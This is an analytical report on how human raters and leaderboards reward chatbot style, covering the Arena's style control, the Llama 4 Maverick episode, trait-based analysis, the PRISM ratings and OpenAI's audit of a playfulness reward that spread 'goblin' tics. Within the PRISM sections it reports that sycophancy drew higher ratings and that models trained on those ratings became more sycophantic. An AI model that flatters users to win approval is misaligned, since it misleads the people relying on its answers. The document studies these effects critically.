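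In these close battles, surface features still predicted the result slightly better than the models' win rates did. Given a random win and a random loss, a prediction from style ranked the win higher 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for a prediction from win rates. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. I think the evidence supports a much weaker claim, because the battles were selected for nearly equal win rates, which limited how well win rates could predict the result. Well-organised answers may also be better reasoned, so the formatting itself may not explain the wins.

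Like AlpacaEval's length term, each style term in the Arena's published formula has a single coefficient for all prompts. Caoui instead let voters' style preferences vary with the prompt and found large differences. Complex language was associated with more votes in mathematics and coding but fewer in most requests for practical advice. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance. If these differences are real, an average coefficient will correct too much for some questions and too little for others.

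Caoui, like Lambert, counts style as part of what the user gets and doesn't subtract it. Caoui estimates that improvements in "model intelligence" account for 71% of users' gains from new models in coding between 2024 and 2025, but that tone, readability and formatting account for 44% to 47% of the gains in practical guidance. These estimates have the same problem with unobserved quality, but they suggest that a style-controlled ranking would be a poor guide for someone choosing a chatbot for everyday advice. It would be more useful for someone who plans to set the format and tone themselves.

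### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) applies the same kind of regression to a different group of users. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations, runs a chat application where registered users talk to a model of their choice. The application occasionally offers to compare that model's next response with another model's, with both names hidden. Coding makes up 12% of the prompts, compared with 26% in data the Arena released in July 2025.

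These users also favoured long answers. The left response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The regression controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements, and loading time. It uses plain differences, whereas the Arena uses ratios. It also includes a term for whether a response came from the model the user was already talking to.

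Scale AI reports the effects as changes in rank. The table gives a selection.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

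The length control lowered the two Gemini models, which wrote the longest responses. The Markdown control helped OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used. The Markdown control has a clear purpose here, because the setup may have caused the lack of formatting.

More surprisingly, responses that took longer to load won more often, so controlling for loading time lowers the scores of slow models. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but also says that unobserved confounders could explain the association. Extra reasoning is an obvious candidate. In Scale AI's own data, the "Thinking" versions of Claude, which spend extra time reasoning before they answer, beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If slow responses win partly because the extra reasoning improved them, controlling for loading time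 removes some of that improvement from the score.

Caoui reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Arena votes. Among models with similar benchmark scores, voters liked reasoning models less, which Caoui attributes to their slowness. The two results aren't strictly contradictory, since Scale AI measured the wait and Caoui inferred its effect from the type of model. But neither clearly shows whether users would vote differently if the same response arrived later. An application could test this by delaying some responses at random.

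### The Arena in late 2026

The Arena still uses style control. Its operators have become a company, first named LMArena and now Arena. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding style features as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model. Arena publishes versions with and without style control for four of its ten leaderboards (text, vision, search and document), but not for those covering web development, images and video. In December 2025, LMArena publicly released the package that computes the rankings, including the extension for style features.

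Style control probably still uses length and Markdown counts as its features. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations in July 2025, lists token and Markdown counts as the data for style control and doesn't mention tone or emoji. It also found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. Chen and colleagues had said that sentiment control would soon come to every category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, with entries up to October 26, 2026, doesn't list this change.

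The company has at least accepted that one set of style effects doesn't suit every use. In August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. It said it would study the effects specific to search.

In May 2026 Arena used the same regression technique to correct for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to remove its effect from the strength scores.

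LMSYS also said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials on the effects of length and Markdown. There is no sign that it or its successors did so. According to Arena's leaderboard policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the changelog has recorded every change of method since July 2025. The changelog contains no such trial, though a trial that led to no change might not appear there.

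Chatbot Arena could test the effect of formatting with a fairly simple trial. It could show randomly assigned voters an answer either with its Markdown or as plain text, then compare how often each version won. Since the words would be identical, differences in correctness couldn't explain the result. Length would be harder to test this way, because a shorter version of an answer usually leaves something out.

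## Which traits raters reward, and the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena but credited it to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model that people could download. The Arena listed that version in second place as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

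Meta had therefore disclosed that the ranked model was experimental, but it didn't explain in its announcement how the two versions differed or warn that the released one might rank lower. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the Arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta told the press that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat.

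In an April 8 response reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the Arena and promised to update its policies.

The experimental version fell from second place to fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder doesn't specify whether that rank included style control, but the versions were about 30 places apart if it didn't and 27 if it did. The gap in strength is less dramatic, because many models had nearly equal scores. The experimental version's controlled score, 1307, was 110 points below the one Meta advertised. Style may not account for the whole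 difference, because the two scores come from separate regressions and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained on test questions. He attributed complaints of uneven quality to outside services that were still adjusting their set-ups. Those set-ups may explain some bad answers, but LMArena's statement makes clear that the ranked model was also different from the released one. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

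Arena's rules are now stricter. Under the policy dated April 30, 2026, Arena lists only models that are available to the public or soon will be. A developer who wants a score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. The same policy lets developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can change a model's manner considerably. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that permission.

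*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta models being tested on the main Arena shortly before the release, and 43 including the vision leaderboard. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck, because the top score is likely to be one that the votes happened to overstate. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, simulated this benefit and reported about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 in their main text. Arena replied that the simulation rests on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary, and estimated the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also entered one model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069.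 Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance. New votes correct for luck but not for voters' tastes, so if voters reward enthusiasm, the most enthusiastic of 27 versions will keep its advantage however many people vote.

### Measuring traits by name

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that compares responses on named traits, which can cover qualities such as enthusiasm that counts of headers or tokens miss. For each of 40 traits, such as "is more verbose" and "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more", a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks which one shows the trait more, or marks both or neither. The toolkit then compares these marks with another set of choices. If those choices are human votes, the comparison shows which traits go with winning.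 If they always select one model's responses, it shows which traits that model displays more than its rivals.

The measure of agreement is called strength:

strength = κ × relevance

κ = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

relevance = comparisons with a valid choice of one response / all comparisons

Agreement is the share of valid comparisons in which the two sets of choices match. Cohen's kappa, written κ, rescales agreement so that 0 means no better than chance, 1 means the choices always match and −1 means they never do. Chance agreement is fixed at one half because the toolkit shuffles the order of the responses before the judge reads them. The usual formula instead estimates chance agreement from how often each side picks the first or second position. When the toolkit compares models, that formula makes kappa zero or undefined for every trait, because the target model is always in the same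 position in the data.

Suppose that in 25 of 100 votes, the judge finds that one response admits its limits more than the other. Voters prefer that response in 10 of the 25 and the other in 15. Agreement is 40%, so κ is −0.2. Relevance is 0.25, so the strength is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05. Strength also equals matches minus mismatches, divided by all comparisons, which here is (10 − 15) / 100 = −0.05.

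But the same −0.05 could arise if the judge found a difference in 95 cases and voters preferred the response that admitted its limits in 45 and the other response in 50. Voters would then hardly care about a common trait, whereas in the 25-case example they clearly dislike a rare one. So the strength can be close to zero even when a trait has a considerable effect on the few responses that show it.

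Findeis and colleagues include relevance because rare traits would otherwise dominate the results. In their Arena data, "is more offensive" applied to only 70 of 10,000 comparisons, but its κ was 0.74, the highest of any trait. The more offensive response won about 87% of those comparisons. Some of these voters may have asked for a roast. Multiplying κ by relevance reduces the trait's strength to 0.005.

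### What voters favoured

The Arena data came from 10,000 English-language conversations between June and August 2024. These are the five traits that voters favoured most and the five they disfavoured most.

| Favoured trait | Strength | Disfavoured trait | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | −0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
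| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

None of these preferences is overwhelming. The judge found a formatting difference in 7,082 comparisons, so a strength of 0.17 means the more structured response won about 62% of them.

Formatting and verbosity have almost the same strength here, although length had a much larger coefficient than formatting in the Arena's regression. Strength measures one trait at a time, so the figure for formatting probably includes some of the effect of length. The Arena's coefficient for lists also included some of that effect when LMSYS left length out of the regression.

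The figures for confidence and admitting limits fit Caoui's finding that Arena voters disliked tentative answers. They suggest that answer A in the sand example would lose some votes for including "I may be wrong." But, as in HH-RLHF, voters may have objected only to the evasions that can come with honest doubt.

Factual correctness is the trait in the table that is most clearly a matter of substance. Its value of 0.11 may not show that voters recognise accurate answers, because the judge's marks for correctness tended to agree with its marks for formatting, verbosity, examples and confidence. Findeis and colleagues think these traits often do occur together, but that the judge's marks may make the connection look stronger than it is.

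Part of the apparent reward for accuracy could be a reward for long, confident answers that the judge mistook for accurate ones. Two of the researchers labelled 101 comparisons for ten of the traits without seeing the judge's answers. Where both the humans and the judge marked a trait as present, the judge picked the same response as the humans 95% of the time for verbosity, 89% for formatting and 84% for confidence, but only 64% for factual correctness, where guessing would give 50%. The two researchers agreed on correctness 90% of the time, so the task wasn't hopelessly unclear.

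The judge also labels whether each trait applies, which affects the trait's strength through relevance. For concision, these labels matched the humans' only 59% of the time. This may be why verbosity and concision, which are opposites, have strengths of 0.16 and −0.09 rather than strengths of equal size.

### Experts, other people and an AI annotator

Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. All favoured much the same traits. The table shows the five traits they differed on most, with separate figures for the two sets of expert votes and the two sets of non-expert votes.

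| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

The experts' preferences were generally the weakest and GPT-4 Turbo's the strongest, but the differences were small. On verbosity, GPT-4 Turbo's preference was only slightly stronger than the non-experts'. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI annotators may follow simpler rules than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts.

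These figures don't establish that experts look past style to substance. Random variation in a rater's choices also brings agreement closer to one half, which weakens every preference, positive or negative. If experts were paying more attention to accuracy, we might expect their votes to show a distinctly stronger preference for factual correctness. That trait isn't among the five with the largest differences, so its strength differed by at most about 0.06 between any two sets of votes. But the judge recognises correctness poorly, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

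The traits raters reward also depend on the kind of conversation. The preference for verbose answers is about twice as strong in MultiPref as in the Arena data. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, people also favoured verbose and confident answers, but they preferred politer and less casual language than Arena voters did.

### A second judge

Another judge may apply the same trait names differently. To check this, Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the marking for ten models, each compared with GPT-4o on 500 prompts. The two judges agreed well overall, and where both found a significant difference between a model and GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. On some traits, though, they marked the same responses very differently. The examples below include some of the largest disagreements.

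| Model | Trait | Strength with Gemini as judge | Strength with Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Chat | More verbose | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More bold and italics | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | More confident statements | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More polite | 0.47 | −0.22 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | Admits limits or uncertainty more | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Both judges can identify which response is longer or has more bold text, but judging confidence and politeness takes more interpretation. For example, GPT-5.1 Chat gives much shorter answers than GPT-4o, and Claude may have treated that brevity as confidence.

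Findeis and colleagues checked whether each judge favoured models from its own family. The average effect was small, about 0.02, but on individual traits, changing the judge could shift the difference between two families by as much as 0.54. They can't tell whether the shift comes from favouritism or from judges interpreting the trait differently, and they recommend confirming such differences with a judge from another family.

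This matters most for traits like humility. The human check didn't cover "acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more", and the two judges differed noticeably on it for some models. The −0.05 in the Arena data is therefore less certain than its narrow confidence interval (−0.06 to −0.04) makes it look. The interval accounts for random variation in which comparisons were sampled, but not for errors in how the judge identifies the trait.

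### How the two Mavericks differed

Findeis and colleagues had no access to the experimental Maverick, so they studied it through the battles that LMArena published. They gave the released version the prompts from those battles, then had Gemini compare each new answer with the experimental version's original one.

The experimental version was more verbose (0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95), used more bold and italics (0.96) and more personal pronouns (0.94), and engaged more actively with the user (0.95). A strength of 0.97 means the judge found it more verbose in at least 97% of the comparisons. It was less concise (−0.75), less formal (−0.37) and somewhat worse at following a requested output format (−0.14). The two versions hardly differed in how much they admitted their limits (−0.03).

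This fits LMArena's description of a model customised to please people, and the extra length matches what Arena voters had favoured in 2024. But the comparison doesn't use any votes, so it shows only how the versions differ. The published battles compared the experimental version with models from other developers, so their votes don't show how often people would prefer it to the released version.

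Even direct votes between the two versions would not be enough to tell which trait mattered. The experimental answer was almost always longer, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted, so a regression would have hardly any pairs for estimating each effect separately. If voters had chosen it 70% of the time, either enthusiasm or length could explain the whole advantage.

After the Arena controlled for length and Markdown, the experimental version still ranked fifth, far above the released version, which ranked 32nd. But the control didn't include enthusiasm, engagement or personal pronouns, on which the two versions differed almost as much as on length. The experimental version also lost rank when the Arena's regression included tone and emoji, so some of its remaining lead may have come from its manner rather than from better answers. To find out how much, researchers would need to compare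 answers that differ in enthusiasm but have the same length, formatting and content.

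## Stated priorities, trait phrases and ratings in the PRISM dataset

A regression is more likely to separate style features when people rate many models' answers to the same question than it was with the two Mavericks. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes such ratings, collected in November and December 2023. Participants first used sliders to say how important they found qualities such as factuality and safety. They then typed a question of their choice, read answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100.

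Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used these scores in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* to study which features of an answer people reward, and whether these match what they say they want. (This is not the Chen who studied tone on the Arena.) In their data, 1,396 participants rated 29,347 opening answers from 21 models.

The models are old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. About one answer in eight stops mid-sentence because it hit a length cap. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep to about 50 words so that length wouldn't distort the ratings, and the median answer has 57. Current models write differently, so people may not weigh a particular phrase today as they did in 2023. The age of the models matters less to whether counting phrases is a good way to measure a trait.

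### Comparing answers to the same question

Chen and colleagues fitted this regression:

rating = conversation effect + model effect + position effect + sum of (weight × feature) + error

The conversation effect accounts for whatever the answers to one question have in common, including the topic and how generous the rater is. The model effect corresponds to the strength scores in the Arena's regression. The position effect accounts for where on the screen an answer appeared.

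Controlling for model and position matters a great deal here, because these two alone accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding all twelve features that Chen and colleagues measured raised this only to 25.6%. In an earlier regression without these controls, Kirk and colleagues found that refusals went with ratings about 9 points lower. Without the controls, a model that refused often and also wrote badly would make refusals appear to lower ratings more than they did, and Kirk and colleagues recommended adding them. Even with these controls, differences in quality between answers by the same model remain a confounder, as on the Arena.

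### The features and their weights

Seven of the twelve features are text proxies, measurements of the text that stand in for the qualities in the survey. Kirk and colleagues hadn't asked participants about the other five. Each weight is the change in rating, in points, associated with an answer having one standard deviation more of the feature than the other answers to the same question.

| Feature | Surveyed quality | Weight |
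|---|---|---|
| Relevance (similarity in meaning to the question) | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Coherence (few cut-offs or repetitions) | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's self-description | Shared values | 0.83 |
| Viewpoint phrases, such as "on the other hand" | Diversity of views | 0.65 |
| Caution phrases, such as "consult a" or "please note" | Safety | 0.05 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
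| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Positive sentiment | None | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases, such as "great question" or "you are right" | None | 0.09 |
| Refusals and disclaimers, such as "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |

Length has the largest weight, even though Kirk and colleagues tried to keep it constant. Later in each conversation, participants rated pairs of answers from a single model, so differences between models could not affect the ratings. Longer answers still did better in these pairs, but the weight on length was only 1.84.

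Caution phrases and validation phrases are plainly trait markers, but neither was associated with much change in the ratings. The margin of error for caution phrases is about 0.3 points either way. Each weight is for an increase of one standard deviation, which can be a small amount for a rare phrase, so the effect of one whole phrase may be larger than the weight suggests. Chen and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the count, which rises by 0.69 when an answer goes from no validation phrases to one. If the standard deviation were 0.25, that phrase would be associated with a change of only about a quarter of a point on the 100-point scale.

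A weight near zero could also be an average over people who enjoy praise and people who dislike it, so Chen and colleagues let each weight vary between participants. They estimated no lasting differences between people in the weight on validation phrases, and any differences for caution phrases were indistinguishable from chance. For length, the spread between people was about three quarters as large as the average weight. But the median participant had only six conversations, so the analysis could have missed modest differences in how people react to a rare phrase.

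The weight on caution phrases also rose with the length of the participant's question, by about half a point per standard deviation. Perhaps people who described their situation at length were more often asking about something where a warning was useful.

### The lens model

The weight of 0.05 is evidence that people don't care about carefulness only if caution phrases make an answer seem careful. Psychologists describe this step with the lens model of judgment. A reader can't observe a quality such as accuracy or safety directly and has to infer it from cues, much as a shopper judges from a banana's colour whether it is ripe. Cues vary in how well they indicate the quality and in how much readers rely on them. In the sand example, a user with no way to weigh sand might trust answer B because it explains why the figure varies.

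After each conversation, PRISM participants rated their favourite opening answer on the seven surveyed qualities. Chen and colleagues tested whether these ratings rose with each feature, measured as the difference between the favourite and the other answers. The association between caution phrases and perceived safety was −0.01, where 1 would mean that a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature went with a one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived quality. Only two text proxies had noticeably stronger associations, coherence with perceived fluency (0.09) and viewpoint phrases with perceived diversity of views (0.08).

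Chen and colleagues hadn't chosen length to represent any quality, but it had an association of 0.09 with perceived factuality. Lists and headings had an association of 0.07 with perceived helpfulness. These associations are also weak, but they are stronger than those for the measures designed to represent these qualities. Participants may have taken length as a sign of information, or the longer answers may have contained more facts. Chen and colleagues didn't independently check the answers' accuracy, so they can't tell which.

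Participants gave their favourite answers an average of 85 out of 100 for safety, which left little room for any feature to raise the rating. The phrase list also has obvious gaps. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) quotes a PRISM conversation in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model gave an outdated answer, "Jacob Zuma". The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking the latest sources.

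That advice would score zero because it contains none of the listed caution phrases, although most readers would call it cautious. "I may be wrong" isn't on the list either. Conversely, "there is no risk, so go ahead" would count as cautious because the list includes the word "risk". Similarly, if GPT-4 had named Zuma in the same sentence, its answer would have had the same number of capitalised words and the same score on the factuality proxy.

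### Three ways to measure a quality

Chen and colleagues' main question was whether people who say a quality matters to them reward it more. They let the weight on each quality vary with its stated importance:

weight = β + γ × stated priority

The priority is relative to the same person's other priorities, in standard deviations, because most people rated nearly everything as important. If γ is positive, people who give safety a high priority reward safer answers more than other people do. If γ is zero, their stated priorities do not predict their ratings.

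The result depended on which of three measures of the quality the researchers used: the text proxy, a "lens composite" or a perceived profile. The composite combines all twelve features, weighted by how well they predict participants' impressions of the quality. The profile is other participants' average impression of the model that wrote the answer, and doesn't use the text. To avoid circularity, Chen and colleagues built the composites and profiles from half of the participants and tested them on the other half. They also removed the part of each impression that the participant's own priorities predicted, in case people who value safety, for example, tend to see more of it.

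| Measure | Average γ, seven qualities | Standard error | γ for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Lens composite | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Perceived profile | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

These figures are in rating points, not correlations. Suppose two models differ by one standard deviation in how safe other people find them. Someone whose priority for safety is one standard deviation higher than another person's would favour the safer model by about 0.9 points more. This difference is small compared with the 52-point span of ratings within a typical conversation, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

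It is also unlikely that the profiles simply identify good models. When Chen and colleagues mismatched priorities and profiles, for example by pairing the priority for one quality with the profile for another, the average γ was −0.06. With the correct pairs and no other measure in the regression, it was 0.93. It fell to 0.29, still clearly above zero, when they removed the general impression of quality that the seven profiles share.

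### Ignored traits and poor counts

If a phrase count doesn't predict ratings, raters may be ignoring the trait, or the count may be a poor measure of it. The same doubt applies to any count of trait words, including counts from agents told to act out a personality. The contrast between the proxies and the profiles is evidence for poor measurement. If people's stated priorities were unrelated to their ratings, the profiles should have produced a γ near zero as well.

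Another result supports this reading. Some participants wrote in their feedback that they wanted shorter answers, and Chen and colleagues found that these people gave length less weight in their other conversations, even when the request came first. The regression can evidently detect a match between what people ask for and what they reward, at least when both concern a feature as easy to measure as length.

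But the profiles also differ from the phrase counts in that they average many people's impressions, which removes much of the noise in any single judgment. They vary only between models, so they can't show that anyone rewarded a particular careful answer over a careless one by the same model. The lens composite varies between answers and would have made a fairer comparison, but it barely predicted new participants' impressions of safety (a correlation of 0.01), and its average γ wasn't reliably different from either of the others. Chen and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the gap comes from measuring the right thing and how much from averaging. They suggest having independent readers label the answers without seeing the ratings.

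Both explanations are probably partly right for safety. The caution count is a poor measure, but participants also seem to have given safety less weight than other qualities when they chose. Kirk and colleagues asked them how much each quality influenced their choice. For most qualities, when a participant's favourite did well on the quality, the participant also tended to say it had influenced their choice. This link was much weaker for safety, possibly because few of the conversations involved any danger.

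### Validation phrases and sycophancy

Chen and colleagues can't run the same checks on validation phrases. Participants never rated how warm or flattering an answer seemed, so the data can't show whether "great question" affected either impression. Findeis and colleagues mark traits with a judge model that reads the whole answer, so their marks don't depend on a fixed list of phrases.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such a judge when they brought back 530 PRISM participants in 2025. Each participant talked to four versions of Llama 3.1, two of which the researchers had trained on the PRISM ratings. GPT-5.4 scored the models' responses from 1 to 10 on four traits, including sycophancy. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a participant rating 2.25 points higher. Participants' ratings did not differ detectably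 between responses that took a clear position and those that hedged, although Arena voters had disliked tentative answers.

The 2.25 isn't directly comparable with the 0.09 for validation phrases, because the units differ and Kirk and colleagues describe no model or conversation effects in this regression. Some of the apparent reward for sycophancy may therefore arise because the more sycophantic models were better in other ways.

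The two models trained on the PRISM ratings scored half a point higher on sycophancy than the others, even though validation phrases had almost no weight in those ratings. The most likely explanation is that people rewarded flattery in forms that the phrase list doesn't cover, such as taking the user's side on a controversial question. Length may account for part of the increase, because the trained models also wrote longer answers and longer answers tended to get higher sycophancy scores.

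## OpenAI's audit of a reward for playful language

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) explains how ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins in answers about other things. OpenAI had rewarded a general trait, playfulness, in a model's answers, and later found that the reward favoured those two words, which nobody had thought to watch for. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had to choose their validation phrases in advance.

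ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which adds a system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included the line "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." Its published parts don't mention any creatures. OpenAI also used a reward to encourage this personality during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns to write more like those that score well. The intended trait was playfulness, and "goblin" became a marker of it, for example when a model called a software fault a little goblin.

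### Counting the words

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had seen a few of each. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These percentages don't show how common the words were, and OpenAI didn't find the level alarming at the time.

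Comparing counts before and after a release also can't identify the cause, because a new model differs from the old one in many ways. The starting date is uncertain too. Ace Linguist (2026), a linguistics blog, reports both words in its author's chats from GPT-4o onwards. One person's chats are weak evidence, but an early start is plausible because a reward can only increase a word the model already uses occasionally.

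The problem grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when some users complained that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. This time OpenAI split the count by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The average Nerdy response therefore had (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as many mentions as the average response from all other settings combined.

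OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration alone doesn't show that training caused it. Any model might mention a few goblins when asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more often about fantasy games.

The change within each personality is better evidence. PC Gamer's news article *Where the goblins came from*, which has the same title as OpenAI's post, reports the change in goblin mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

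| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

Mentions under Nerdy rose about 40-fold between the two releases. If the prompt and its users changed little, they can't explain a rise that large, and the most likely cause is a change in the model.

Small tests can miss a habit like this. Just before OpenAI published its explanation, the forum post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* described an attempt to get five GPT models to mention goblins by asking short questions ten times each. GPT-5.5 never mentioned them when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post presented such results as evidence against a cause in preference training, then added a link to OpenAI's account and conceded the point. If a model mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers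 to a question, ten attempts would miss the habit about 90% of the time. Arena had far more conversations to search, and its plot of creature words across GPT models confirmed the trend.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI then looked for the part of training that favoured the words. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that contained neither. Of the reward signals used in training, the one for the Nerdy personality stood out. OpenAI doesn't give a formula, but the simplest version of the comparison would be:

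uplift = average over tasks of (mean reward of outputs with the words − mean reward of outputs without them)

Suppose a model writes eight explanations of why a program crashes. Two blame a goblin and score 0.8 and 0.7, and the other six average 0.6. The uplift for this task is the difference between the two groups' averages, 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. In the audit, the uplift was positive in 76.2% of the datasets.

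Comparing outputs for the same task removes one confounder. A request for a fantasy story may invite goblins and also tend to produce playful, high-scoring answers, so a comparison across all tasks would attribute the request's effect on scores to the word "goblin". Training stage is another confounder. If rewards and mentions of goblins both increase during training, outputs that use the word will tend to score higher even if the word itself doesn't raise the score. The comparison should therefore also match outputs by training stage, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

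The 76.2% figure measures how often the uplift was positive, not how large it was, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. The smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the words made no difference and the datasets were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3% of the time, and less often with more datasets. Chance is even less likely to explain the result because the counts had already pointed to the same personality.

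A more serious problem is that outputs containing the word are probably different in other ways too. An answer that blames a goblin may also have more jokes and livelier comparisons, and it may be longer. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that longer responses give any phrase more chances to appear. OpenAI designed the reward to favour playful answers, so if those answers happened to contain more goblins, the reward would produce a positive uplift even when working exactly as intended.

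This doesn't much weaken the audit as an explanation of why the word spread. Training makes whole high-scoring answers more likely, so "goblin" can become more common even if only the jokes around it earn the reward.

This distinction matters more for the repair. If the word itself earns the reward, developers can correct that one preference and keep the rest. If whimsy in general earns it, suppressing "goblin" will probably just make the model switch to another creature. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words too, so the preference was probably wider than the two words in the audit.

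Editing the answers would isolate the effect of the word "goblin". A researcher could take an answer that mentions "a little goblin in the date parser", change "goblin" to "fault" and score both versions. Changing it to "badger" would test whether other creatures have the same effect. The researcher could also add a goblin to a plain answer, although the answer might lose reward because the goblin sounded out of place. Other researchers have tested reward models in related ways, by inserting set phrases or rewriting responses twice. OpenAI had both the reward and the outputs, so this kind of test should have been easy to run, but its account doesn't include one.

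### Spread beyond the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked the two words during training, in samples with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both. For example, if the rate with the prompt went from 1% to 5%, the rate without it might have gone from 0.02% to 0.1%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training.

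Transfer would produce parallel rises, but so would any other part of training that favoured goblins everywhere. A second training run without the Nerdy reward could separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run. In users' conversations, however, mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under Default between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These figures needn't match those from training samples, but ordinary users seem to have received a much weaker form of the habit.

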